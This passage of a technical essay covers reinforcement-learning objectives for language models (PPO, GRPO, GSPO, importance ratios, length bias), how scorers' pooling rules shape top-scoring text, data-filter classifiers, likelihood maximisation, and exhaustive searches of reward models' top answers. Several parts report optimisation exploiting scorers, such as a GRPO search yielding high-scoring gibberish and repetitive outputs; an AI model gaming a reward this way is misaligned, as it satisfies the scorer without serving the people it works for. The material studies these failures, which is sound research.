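A text that the new policy would write twice as often as the old one counts double. This correction is exactly right on average, but the ratio of the two probabilities is a product over all T tokens. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a variance of 0.01, so a typical token has become about 10% more or less likely. The logarithms add up, so the logarithm of the whole product has a variance of 0.01·T. If this logarithm is normally distributed, the ratio has a variance of e^(0.01·T) − 1, because it must average 1.

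| Tokens in the text (T) | Variance of the ratio | Median ratio | Fresh texts that 1,000 old texts are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 819 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 0.61 | 368 |
| 1,000 | about 22,000 | 0.007 | 0.05 |

The last column uses a common rule of thumb, dividing the number of samples by 1 plus the variance. At 1,000 tokens, about 94% of the texts have a ratio below 1, mostly far below, and a few have enormous ratios. The update then depends almost entirely on which of those few are in the batch.

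Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, call the full correction usually intractable for this reason, and work out when a common shortcut is safe. The shortcut multiplies each token's term by that token's own ratio instead of the product. If the ratio at position t is 1 + δ_t and every δ_t is tiny, the product is close to 1 + Σ_t δ_t and the shortcut gives nearly the right gradient. If every token in a 20-token text becomes 1% more likely, the sum gives 1.20 and the product is 1.22. But for 1,000 tokens, the sum gives 11 and the product is about 21,000.

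Even new samples can differ slightly from what the model being trained would produce, because developers usually generate text with one program and train with another, and the two round numbers differently. When Zheng and Lin's team left out the correction for this mismatch, training collapsed quickly even though they used each batch only once. Their 30-billion-parameter model was a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. A rounding difference can send a token through different sub-networks and change its probability abruptly.

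Theory guarantees little at these lengths. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives limits on how far the shortcut's predicted improvement can be from the real one. If the old and new policies differ by at most 0.0001 nats at any token, the classical limit on this error is T(T − 1) × 0.0001. That is 0.04 for 20 tokens and 1,677 for 4,096 tokens, although the score can't exceed 1. The paper's own, tighter limits reduce 1,677 to 8.2 in an example where few tokens differ that much. A limit above 1 guarantees nothing, but because it covers the worst case, it doesn't show that training will fail.

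Li and colleagues propose discarding any text in which even one token has changed too much. This restores a guarantee but discards long texts more often than short ones. If each token had a one-in-10,000 chance of changing too much, the rule would discard 0.2% of 20-token texts and 34% of 4,096-token texts.

### Value models and PPO's clipping

A value model addresses credit assignment by predicting the final score from an unfinished text, like the model V in guided decoding. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the change in that prediction when the token is added. In the toy case, a perfect value model would remove all the noise from the other positions, so the number of texts needed would no longer grow with length.

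Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the usual algorithm for training on human preferences, relies on a value model. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with this. The value model is usually about as large as the generator, so it takes up a great deal of memory and computation, and its predictions become harder to get right as answers get longer. Wrong predictions add noise to the gradient and, as Salimans and colleagues warn, can also bias it, which more samples won't correct.

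PPO deals with outdated samples by clipping. Let w be a token's importance ratio and A its advantage. PPO maximises

min(w·A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where clip(…) replaces w with the nearest value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the expression stops growing once the token has become 20% more likely, so the token exerts no further pull on the weights. With a negative advantage, the pull ends once the token has become 20% less likely.

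Clipping takes little compute, but it is applied to each token separately. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, none comes near the clipping limit, yet the whole text becomes about 21,000 times as likely. Clipping also works in only one direction for each sign of the advantage. Li and colleagues point out that a very large ratio combined with a negative advantage is not clipped at all. That makes sense if the generator has started to overuse a bad token, but PPO also applies the full penalty when a rounding difference has turned a probability of 0.001 into 0.9, which gives a ratio of 900.

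### GRPO and its group baseline

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use a value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Four answers that score 1, 2, 3 and 6 have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.87, so their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage.

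GRPO saves the memory a second large model would need, but it goes back to one number per text, which is a noisy signal. It also divides by the standard deviation, so scores of 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 3.06 produce exactly the same four advantages as 1, 2, 3 and 6. Liu and colleagues criticise this step because it gives extra weight to questions that are so easy or so hard that nearly all answers get the same mark. A learned scorer makes the problem worse, since differences of a hundredth of a point between four similar posts may be only error, and GRPO can make them count as much as differences of a whole point.

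GRPO proved fragile on large mixture-of-experts models. *Intern-S1* (2025) reports severe instability when its developers applied GRPO-style training directly to such a model. Zheng and Liu's team found that in one 48-layer model, a single update changed about 10% of the sub-networks that processed the same text. They also saw runs collapse and not recover, even after they went back to an earlier checkpoint and retuned the settings.

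### GSPO and its length-normalised ratio

Zheng and Liu's team responded with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO). It keeps GRPO's group baseline but replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole text:

s(y) = (π(y) / π_old(y))^(1/|y|)

Here |y| is the number of tokens, so s is the geometric mean of the token ratios. In the example with a log-variance of 0.01 per token, the logarithm of s has a standard deviation of 0.022 at 20 tokens and 0.003 at 1,000. The ratio now becomes more stable as the text gets longer, instead of exploding. GSPO clips whole texts, and its limits are narrow because s stays close to 1. They were 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO in the same experiments. GSPO excluded about a hundred times as many tokens from training as GRPO did, but Zheng and colleagues still got better results with it from the same amount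 of computation.

But GSPO's ratio, s, no longer corrects for the change of policy. A 1,000-token text that has become 21,000 times as likely has an s of only 1.01. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a trade-off between bias and variance. The full product of token ratios is unbiased but varies widely, while individual token ratios and GSPO's ratio vary less but are biased. GSPO also gives all tokens the same credit, which *HISPO* (2026) criticises because it treats a long chain of reasoning as a single unit. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) adds that GSPO's tight clipping may slow learning. The GSPO-token variant accepts a separate advantage for each token but doesn't compute those advantages.

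The new ratio may not be what makes GSPO work. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares GSPO-style training on a 30-billion-parameter model with and without the sequence ratio as a weight, clipping whole texts in both cases. The learning curves mostly overlap. This was a preliminary test on mathematics, but it suggests that GSPO is stable mainly because it discards texts that have drifted too far.

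Zheng and colleagues have also changed their position. In July 2025 they called GRPO's objective ill-posed because it corrects token by token while the reward belongs to the whole text. In their December paper, they defended token-by-token correction as a sound approximation for small policy changes. They kept training stable by clipping tokens and, when they reused batches, by forcing each token through the same sub-networks as when the generator wrote it.

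### How the algorithm can change length by itself

GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer, so it divides the answer's contribution by its length |o|. With an advantage of +1, each token gets a push of 0.01 in a 100-token answer and 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. With an advantage of −1, the penalties per token are also 0.01 and 0.001. Training therefore favours shorter answers when they are correct and penalises longer answers less when they are wrong.

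The basic estimator contains no such division. Liu and colleagues argue that this bias partly explains why answers grow steadily longer during reasoning training, which many people had taken as a sign that models were learning to reflect. They removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school competition problems with both versions. Answers kept getting longer under GRPO even as the gains in reward slowed, while under Dr. GRPO the growth levelled off and wrong answers to test questions became much shorter. Length rose with reward at first under both algorithms, so the bias accounts for only some of the growth.

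Liu and colleagues found the same error in all five open-source versions of PPO they examined. The code divided by answer length, although PPO's formula, as they state it, doesn't. They say the mistake predates GRPO. GSPO's gradient also contains the factor 1/|y|, and *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a variant of GSPO meant to remove the bias.

Other studies support the same conclusion, some more strongly than others. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it learned from both right and wrong answers than from right ones alone. *R²PO* (2026) reports that under GRPO, wrong answers grew from an average of 281 tokens to 295 while correct ones stayed at 212, but these averages come from only 100 test problems, and the difference could be chance. In Zheng and colleagues' December experiments, dividing by length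 left training stable but lowered the final results.

With a learned scorer, GRPO treats above-average posts the way it treats correct answers. It reinforces the shorter of two posts with the same high score more strongly, and suppresses the longer of two posts with the same low score less, even if the scorer gives length no weight. So if a generator trained this way starts to write short posts, the cause may be the training algorithm and not the scorer.

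### Gwern's music experiment

From November 2019 to January 2020, before most of these repairs existed, Gwern used the full procedure to train a small GPT-2 model to write folk tunes as text, up to 256 tokens long, against a reward model fitted to Gwern's own comparisons. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* reports about 23 rounds of training and rating and about 7,400 ratings, a slight overcount because each tie counted twice. Listening to the pairs took more than 40 hours.

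PPO kept breaking down, at first within about 3,000 steps and later after as many as 9,000. In a final blind test, Gwern preferred the tuned model's tunes to the original model's in 93 of 210 comparisons. If he were equally likely to prefer either model, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten, so the test shows no improvement and only weak evidence of harm.

Gwern mainly blamed the reward model. Some tasks in OpenAI's earlier work had needed up to 60,000 ratings. The pairs in this experiment were also unrelated tunes that differed in every respect, so each comparison revealed little about what made one better. OpenAI had compared continuations of the same opening. Gwern likened this to studying identical twins instead of strangers, because whatever the two texts share can't explain why one is rated higher.

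The toy case also suggests that length was not the main obstacle. For 256 tokens, it requires about 1,000 texts. Gwern's two graphics cards could handle only 18 texts per step, but even at that rate 1,000 texts take fewer than 60 steps, and the runs lasted for thousands. The policy therefore had plenty of samples from which to learn which texts the reward model scored highly, and the repetitive tunes it ended up producing suggest that it did.

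### Feedback on single tokens

In 2020, in response to OpenAI's work on training models to summarise from human preferences, nostalgebraist questioned whether people should score whole texts at all. When a model writes "Paris, the capital of Canada", a reader knows exactly which word is wrong. The usual procedure reduces that knowledge to a single judgment of the whole text, trains a reward model on such judgments, and then uses reinforcement learning to recover the token-level information the reader already had. nostalgebraist suggested letting people mark good and bad tokens directly, then training the model to make the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely.

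One commenter replied that this still requires a way to turn marks into a training signal, and that it looked like OpenAI's approach with a horizon of 1, meaning that each token is credited only with its immediate reward. nostalgebraist agreed that some versions would look like that, but only because the marks supply a reward at every token. With a single reward at the end, a horizon of 1 would credit only the last token, and the earlier ones would not change the model. Gwern saw less need to change the labels. Gwern thought that larger reward models learn more from each rating, so OpenAI's could finally provide a usable signal, and that the better way to use it was gradient ascent on the text.

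The proposal suits errors in one place, such as a false fact, better than it suits jokes, where the punchline depends on the set-up. It also can't account for a post being too long. The data it needs don't exist for a selector like Frank's, because readers like and reblog whole posts.

A reward model can supply token-level rewards without new labels. In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) hide different tokens of an answer, record how the reward model's score changes, and fit a linear formula that gives each token a share of the total score. They do this with two standard methods, SHAP and LIME, and search for the best way to combine the resulting shares with the original reward.

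On a dataset of helpful dialogue, ordinary training with one reward at the end reached an average score of 5.94 and beat the starting model in 48.7% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The best-scoring combination of token rewards reached 6.58 and won 56.3%. On a second dataset, the win rate rose from 57.6% to 64.8%. But the gains depended on which sources of token rewards were used. SHAP alone lowered the win rate on the second dataset to 53.8%, and adding a third source on the first dataset lowered the score to 5.74, below ordinary training.

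Koo and colleagues also argue mathematically that their way of dividing the reward leaves the best possible policy unchanged. Training may reach that policy faster, but if the text that scores highest is bad, it will still score highest.

### Long outputs at scale

Training on long outputs now works. Zhang cites two examples. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, averaged about 23,000 tokens per answer on a 2025 mathematics competition, and software agents in another project used about 131,000 tokens over 64 turns. In their December experiments, Zheng and colleagues allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens in most runs and 65,536 in others. Once they had stabilised training, three different starting points led to similar final performance. *Glasseek* (2026) bases its training of search agents on GSPO, and *Thomson* (2026) describes GSPO training that reuses samples up to five policy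 versions old.

Most of these successes involve tasks with checkable answers, where a high reward usually means the answer is right. Variance is calculated the same way for a learned scorer, and in 2026 a search for high-scoring gibberish used GRPO with outputs of 2,048 tokens.

Zheng and Lin's experiments used 1,024 answers per update. Each update took 5 to 6 GPU hours, and the experiments took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours in total. In the toy case, detecting the effect of one token in a 20,000-token text takes 80,000 samples, which is 78 updates of that size, or 390 to 470 GPU hours. A 200-token blog post needs only about 800 samples, fewer than one update contains. For posts of that length, the outcome of training depends much more on which texts the scorer rewards than on how hard the search is.

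## How a scorer's arithmetic can favour short and pure text

A scorer must combine many tokens into one number. The rule it uses, called the pooling rule, can by itself determine what the highest-scoring text looks like. This is easiest to see in a scorer that gives each token a fixed weight regardless of context. Suppose "love" has a weight of 3, "sea" has 1, and "of" and "the" have 0. Suppose also that every string of tokens is a candidate, so the top result does not depend on chance or on a text generator.

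### Averages and purity

If the scorer averages the weights, "love" scores 3 and "love of the sea" scores (3 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1. No longer text can do better than "love", and the proof takes two lines. Let m be the highest weight in the vocabulary, and let a text have n tokens with weights w₁ to wₙ:

(w₁ + … + wₙ)/n ≤ (m + … + m)/n = m

The two sides are equal only if every single weight equals m.

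So no text scores higher than the best token on its own, and only repetitions of top-weighted tokens score as high. Such text is pure, meaning that every part of it carries the feature the scorer rewards.

Averaging doesn't favour short text as such. "Love love love" also scores 3, and so does "love" a thousand times over. Shortness comes in through grammar. Adding a token of weight w to a text of n tokens with average A changes the average by (w − A)/(n + 1), so a token helps only if its weight is above the current average. Sentences need words like "of" and "the", which almost always pull a high average down. If the text also has to be readable, the winner will tend to be a single word or a brief exclamation. (Short texts also have more variable averages, which matters for chance extremes, a separate subject.)

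### Sums and length

If the scorer sums the weights, the ranking reverses. "Love" scores 3, but "love of the sea" scores 4, because "of" and "the" no longer lower the score and "sea" adds 1. A dull essay of 400 words with an average weight of 0.5 scores 200.

If a scorer sums token weights and any weight is positive, no text has the highest score, because repeating that token always raises the total. Each extra "love", for example, adds 3. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the highest-scoring text is "love" repeated 1,000 times, which is as pure as the winner under averaging but as long as the limit allows.

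Subtracting a fixed penalty for each token lowers every weight by the same amount, but no penalty makes a text of moderate length the sole winner. With a penalty of 2, "love" still has a weight of 1, so the winner is still 1,000 repetitions. With a penalty of 4, every weight is negative and the empty text wins with a score of 0. With a penalty of exactly 3, any number of repetitions of "love" ties with the empty text.

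Diminishing returns for repeated words can make a scorer favour varied text. If the scorer counts each distinct word only once, "love sea" scores 4 and repeating either word adds nothing. With a real vocabulary, the highest-scoring text would be a long, ungrammatical list of every word with a positive weight.

### Minimum, maximum and product

A scorer that takes the minimum gives a text the weight of its lowest-weighted token. "Love" scores 3 and "love of the sea" scores 0. Adding a token can never raise the minimum, so the winners are the same as for the average. But the two rules treat ordinary texts very differently. For example, a text with 99 "love"s and one "of" has an average of 2.97 and a minimum of 0.

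Taking the maximum has the opposite effect, because an extra token can never lower it. "Love" and "love of the sea" both score 3, and so does any novel with "love" in it, whatever the rest of the text is. In practice this favours long texts, which have more chances to contain the best token.

Some scorers estimate a probability for each token, such as the chance that a reader will accept it, and multiply them. Suppose the probabilities are 0.9 for "love", 0.6 for "sea" and 0.5 each for "of" and "the". Then "love" scores 0.9, "love love" 0.81 and "love of the sea" 0.135. Each added token lowers the product unless its probability is 1, so the highest-scoring non-empty text is the single token "love". If the rules allow an empty text, it scores higher still, because a product with no factors equals 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of negative numbers, so each added token still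 lowers the score.

| Pooling rule | "love" | "love of the sea" | Shape of the highest-scoring text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3 | 1 | Pure, of any length; short if it must be grammatical |
| Sum, some weights positive | 3 | 4 | Pure and as long as the limit allows |
| Sum, all weights negative (each lowered by 4) | −1 | −12 | Empty, or the single best token |
| Sum over distinct words | 3 | 4 | Contains every word with a positive weight |
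| Minimum | 3 | 0 | Pure, of any length |
| Maximum | 3 | 3 | Anything that contains the best token |
| Product of probabilities | 0.9 | 0.135 | Empty, or the single best token |

### fastText and the filtering of training data

*Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) introduced fastText, a widely used classifier that averages fixed weights. It looks up a vector for each word, averages the vectors and passes the result to a linear classifier. It trained on more than a billion words in under ten minutes on an ordinary multicore processor.

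That speed is useful for deciding which web pages are worth training a language model on. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on a language model for end-user devices, describes choosing a fastText filter to save computation. Classifiers built on large language models generally perform well, but running them over a whole corpus takes far more computation.

A vector of many numbers looks richer than a single weight, but here it isn't. Zolotov and Kung (2017), in *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier*, prove this by moving the classifier's matrix B inside the average:

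B · (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n = (B·x₁ + … + B·xₙ)/n

The classifier can therefore multiply each word's vector by B in advance and store only the result, which has one number per class. With two classes, such as "keep" and "discard", the probability depends only on the difference between the two numbers, so each word needs only one weight. The logit of a document is the average of its words' weights, and the two-line proof holds exactly. With the weights from the example, fastText would give "love" a 95% chance of being in the good class and "love of the sea" 73%, and no text could get more than 95%.

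Zolotov and Kung set aside bigrams, pairs of neighbouring words, which change the result. fastText can learn vectors for bigrams and average them together with the word vectors. Joulin and colleagues found that bigrams improved accuracy by 1 to 4% on their sentiment tasks. No text can score above the highest weight of any word or pair, and it may be impossible to score that high because a pair can't appear without its two words. Suppose "love" has a weight of 3 and the pair "love love" has a weight of 5. Then "love" scores 3, "love love" scores (3 + 3 + 5)/3 = 3.67, and ten repetitions score 75/19 = 3.95. The score approaches 4 without reaching it, so among repetitions of "love" the longest scores highest. If the pair's weight were below 3, the single word would score highest. fastText also stores its bigrams in 10 million shared slots, so a pair that never occurred in training can have a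 weight learned from unrelated pairs.

A filter ranks only existing documents, and pages that consist of one repeated word are rare and easy to remove by other means. Among normal pages, averaging word weights favours those that use the vocabulary of the good examples throughout. An equally good article scores lower if it has a long menu or a comment section attached.

### What the top-scored documents look like

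*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025), first circulated as *The Data-Quality Illusion*, examined what such filters select. Developers usually collect a small set of good documents, train a classifier to tell them from ordinary web text, and keep the web pages with the highest scores. Many people assume that the selected pages resemble the good set.

The classifier in their experiments worked on document vectors from a neural network, sBert, so the proof about word averages doesn't apply to it. But its score has an arithmetic of its own. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of good and web documents returns

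s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of document x in the two collections. Ranking by s is the same as ranking by the ratio p_good/p_web. Take one document that has a probability of one in a million in both collections, and another with one in ten million among good documents and one in a billion on the web. The first scores 0.5 and the second 0.99, although the second is ten times rarer in the good set. A document can reach the top because it is unlike the web, without being typical of good writing.

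The experiments fit this account. Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter language models on data filtered with increasing strictness. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but beyond a certain point it made the models worse at predicting the good set. With two of the good sets, the strictest filters did worse than no filter. The researchers also split one good set into tenths by score and found that, as the filter became stricter, the models predicted the top tenth better and the bottom tenth much worse. The selected pages resembled only the part of the good set least like the web.

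That slice was useful for training. In one experiment, the researchers used a filter to build a good set large enough to train on directly, and a model trained on it reached 50.1% accuracy. They then used the same set as the examples for a second filter, and a model trained on the top 1% of that filter's selection reached 53.8%. So a scorer's top-rated text can be useful for training even when it poorly represents what the labels marked as good.

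The researchers also found a bias towards short text that pooling didn't cause. The classifier trained on OpenOrca, a good set whose texts are shorter than typical web documents, gave short documents higher scores. The bias disappeared only when the researchers chose shorter web documents for the comparison. A classifier with the same design but a different good set, KnowledgePile, showed no such bias. Somebody who saw only the first classifier's top-scoring documents might have blamed the pooling rule for a fault in the training data.

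### Likelihood as a score

A language model is also a scorer, because it assigns every text a probability. People have long used this probability, called the likelihood, to choose among candidate translations or answers. Its logarithm is a sum over tokens in which no term can be above zero, so adding a token can never raise it. The likelihood measures how expected a text is. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that nothing in the training objective represents whether a statement is correct.

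The single most probable text can be very unlike the texts that usually occur. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely run of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.6^100, or about 6.5 × 10^−23. Any particular run with 60 heads and 40 tails has a probability of 0.6^60 × 0.4^40, which is lower by a factor of 1.5^40, or about 11 million. Yet at a billion runs per second, it would take about half a million years, on average, to see 100 heads. A run with exactly 60 heads turns up about 8% of the time, because there are about 1.4 × 10^28 different runs of that kind.

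All these runs have the same length, so the coin example shows why the most likely output can be uniform, but not why it can be short. To let length vary, suppose there is a 1% chance before each toss that the run ends. The average run now has 99 tosses, but the most likely single outcome is the empty run, with a probability of 1%. A run of one head has a probability of 0.99 × 0.6 × 0.01, or about 0.6%, and each further head multiplies the probability by 0.594. The most likely output can therefore be empty even when the source nearly always produces long, varied runs.

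### Exact search for the likeliest translation

In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) showed that this is true of real translation systems. For each of 2,169 English sentences, they found the likeliest German translation according to a neural translation model. They didn't have to score every possible translation. Extending a partial translation can only lower its score, so the search could abandon it as soon as it fell below the best complete translation found so far, without any risk of missing the likeliest one.

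The most likely translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, and for nearly all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Beam search with ten partial translations scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, while exact search scored 2.1. Beam search missed the most likely translation for 57.7% of the sentences, which kept its output usable. With a larger and better model, the most likely translation was still empty for 25.8% of the sentences.

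When translations had to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times its length. Dividing the score by the translation's length, which turns the sum into an average, fixed the length. On the 48.3% of the test set for which these slower searches are reported, it raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, close to beam search's 37.0. Forcing the output to the length of the human translation, without averaging, gave 37.9.

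Averaging didn't lead to single-word translations here because the terms being averaged aren't fixed weights. The first words of a translation are often harder to predict than later ones, so a longer text can have a higher average.

### The likeliest text of a given length

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a perfect model's most likely output can be bad. Suppose a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good possible abstracts, and a small share of the abstracts in the training data has been lost, each replaced at random by one of ten bad texts. Each good abstract is so improbable that a bad text becomes the most likely output once that share exceeds about 8 × 10^−30. If one training example in a trillion were bad, a perfect model's most likely output would be a bad text, even though the model would write one only once in a trillion attempts. If there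 are only 20 good outputs, as when translating a simple sentence, the share has to exceed a third.

Another kind of noise leaves the most likely text intact. Yoshida and colleagues describe a collection of equally likely 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. A typical sample has about ten errors, and only about one in 38,000 has none. But each error-free story is more likely than any single story with an error, so a search for the most likely text finds one without errors.

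Exact searches on newer models gave results that fit the argument. For LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, the highest-scoring answer was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The figure was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of the model with further training on instructions and conversations. For another 46 prompts, Alpaca's highest-scoring answer was a placeholder meaning "no output". Empty answers scored highest more often for open-ended questions, which have many good answers, than for questions with a single factual answer.

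Yoshida and colleagues then searched for the likeliest text of exactly a given length, up to 12 tokens. They did this for a Chinese–English translation model and a small story-writing model. Nearly all the results were fluent and relevant, provided the length was enough for a complete sentence. For one headline, the log-likelihoods were:

| Length in tokens | Likeliest translation | Log-likelihood, in nats |
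|---|---|---|
| Any | (empty) | −7.91 |
| 4 | Four people died | −9.22 |
| 8 | In Thailand, four people died. | −10.37 |
| 10 | A bomb blast in Thailand killed four people. | −10.63 |
| 12 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | −9.60 |

The 12-token translation is more likely than the 8-token or 10-token one. Extending a text always lowers its likelihood, but a different, longer text can still be more likely. The model gave the empty translation a probability of only about 1 in 2,700, but that was still five times the probability of the best full sentence. In this case, the most likely text was bad because of its length, and the sentences ranked below it were fine. The experiment can't show whether the same holds for 200 tokens, where exact search is impractical.

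### Later results on likelihood

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) returns to favouring likely text. It raises each text's probability to a power α above 1 and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. With α = 4, a text that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method needs no further training or outside scorer, and it raised a base model's reasoning to the level of a model trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes higher.

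The coin example shows the expected effect of such sharpening. With α = 4 and the length fixed at 100 tosses, the average number of heads rises from 60 to 84. If a run can end before any toss, the same sharpening reduces the average length from 99 tosses to less than 0.2, and 85% of runs are empty.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found this collapse in a real model. They show that existing samplers never get close to the sharpened distribution with a realistic amount of computation, and in effect just keep the likeliest of the candidates they generate. When the researchers trained models towards that distribution, the base version of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 collapsed into overly short answers. The version tuned to follow instructions didn't, which they attribute to what it learned about answer length in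 chat training. After training towards the sharpened distribution, the instruction-tuned version solved 78.4% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 75.4% when sampling only favoured likely tokens at each step.

They also compared the sum and the average directly by using each to choose among sampled answers. On the mathematics problems, choosing by average log-likelihood gave the base model 67.2% accuracy, while choosing by the sum gave 62.6%, slightly worse than not choosing at all. The gap was about one point for the tuned model, and there was none for a third model. On a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the two rules gave practically the same accuracy for all three models.

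Likelihood is a weak guide for choosing among answers to the same prompt, which is what a selector does. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, measured how likelihood relates to correctness on six benchmarks. Across different questions, likelier answers were usually more often correct, so likelihood gives some indication of which questions a model can handle. Among 32 answers to one question, the correlation was negative about as often as positive, and its average was above zero only for competition mathematics. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) found that very improbable answers were mostly wrong, but that raising the minimum likelihood further soon stopped helping and then rejected many correct answers. It concludes that likelihood works better as a minimum requirement than as a quantity to maximise.

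### Scorers that read words in context

The averaging proof relies on each token having the same weight everywhere. A transformer computes a token's contribution from the tokens around it, so "love" can raise the score a lot in one sentence and lower it in "I would love to stop reading". Suppose the words "of the sea" raise the weight of "love" from 3 to 8 and that of "sea" from 1 to 6. The average for "love of the sea" is then 3.5, so the longer text scores higher than the single word. Repeating "love" may also lower the average, if the word's weight falls each time it recurs. Frank's selector contained a transformer block, and its input activations already depended on context, so its design did not force a short or pure text to rank first.

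A transformer can still learn something close to an average or a sum if that fits its labels, and the way to find out whether it has is to run searches on real reward models. Some designs also limit how much text can affect the score. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested three filters for educational web pages, all built on a small transformer that can take in 512 tokens at a time, and any text the transformer doesn't take in can't add to the score.

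In one experiment, a language model rewrote 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information unchanged. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 with one filter and from 1.17 to 1.60 with another. At a threshold of 3, the filters accepted between 5% and just over 7% of the rewritten documents whose originals had scored 2 or lower. This resembles the way an average of word weights favours pure text, except that the rewritten documents share a consistent style rather than repeating a word. But the rewriting changed every sentence, so the scores could have risen because the filters add up many small signs of style, or because they recognise an encyclopedia article as a whole.

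## What searches against real reward models have found

Several research groups have searched for the text that real reward models, or language models acting as judges, score highest. Some of the texts they found are a single word, and others are two thousand tokens of repetitive gibberish.

### The best one-word answers

Christian and colleagues ran their exhaustive search on ten reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Nine ranked in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, and the tenth was the best model of its small size. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever "in one word".

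For eight models the winner was "love" in some mix of capital and small letters. The other two put "LIFE" and "freedom" first. Further down, the lists differ more, even for two small models from the same developer. This table leaves out repeats that differ only in capitals, spacing or punctuation:

| Built on Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Score | Built on Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Score |
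|---|---|---|---|
| LOVE | 4.56 | freedom | 3.36 |
| felicity | 4.47 | LOVE | 3.25 |
| sonder | 4.22 | LIFE | 3.20 |
| Wonder | 4.19 | CONNECTION | 2.97 |
| HOPE | 4.16 | imagination | 2.84 |

("Sonder" is a word that the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.)

These are sensible answers, and they score far above the rest of the vocabulary. The Gemma-based model's scores average −5.3 with a standard deviation of 1.4, which puts "LOVE" seven standard deviations above the mean. If the scores were normally distributed, the highest of the model's 256,000 tokens would on average be no more than five standard deviations above the mean. In all ten models, the scores had a longer tail at the top than at the bottom, which fits a question with a few good answers and many bad ones.

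Some high-scoring tokens were poor answers. One 8-billion-parameter model ranked second the special token that marks the end of a text, which is hardly an answer. Its top twenty also included several fragments of program code.

These results are not evidence that reward models favor short text. Every candidate was one token long, and the question called for a one-word answer, so a model that rewards following instructions should score a single word highly.

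Slurs, words for violence and malformed code ranked at the bottom of the lists. Some models also ranked words for minority groups near the bottom, although the question was friendly. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear mostly in unsafe or rejected training examples, and that the models therefore learned to give them low scores in any context.

### How far the models disagree

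Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' scores with human votes from EloEverything, the website that supplied their list of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. About 12,500 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of items. The reward models scored each item as an answer to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept ever.

The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between two reward models was 0.55, which means they agreed on about 78% of pairs on average. The average τ between a model and the voters was 0.29, or agreement on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The voters' favourite, "Universe", had an average rank of 320 among the models. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports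 bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

The voters were volunteers who saw pictures of the items, so a gap between their choices and the models' doesn't prove that the models are faulty. Disagreement among the models is harder to excuse, because they are all meant to predict human preferences, yet the top answer for one can be a very odd choice for another. One reward model's top answer is therefore weak evidence of what another would score highest.

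Common words also tended to score higher. The relation between a word's frequency in English and its score was significant in eight of the ten models when the question asked for the "greatest" thing, in all ten for "best", and in seven for "worst". Part of the reason may be that pleasant words are common. When Christian and colleagues held each word's emotional tone constant, the relation remained significant in five models for "greatest" and only two for "best", but was significant in eight for "worst". They suspect that the reward model inherits the bias from its underlying language model, which was trained to assign common words higher probability. The bias is weak enough that rare words such as "felicity" and "sonder" can still score near the top.

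### What a few more tokens add

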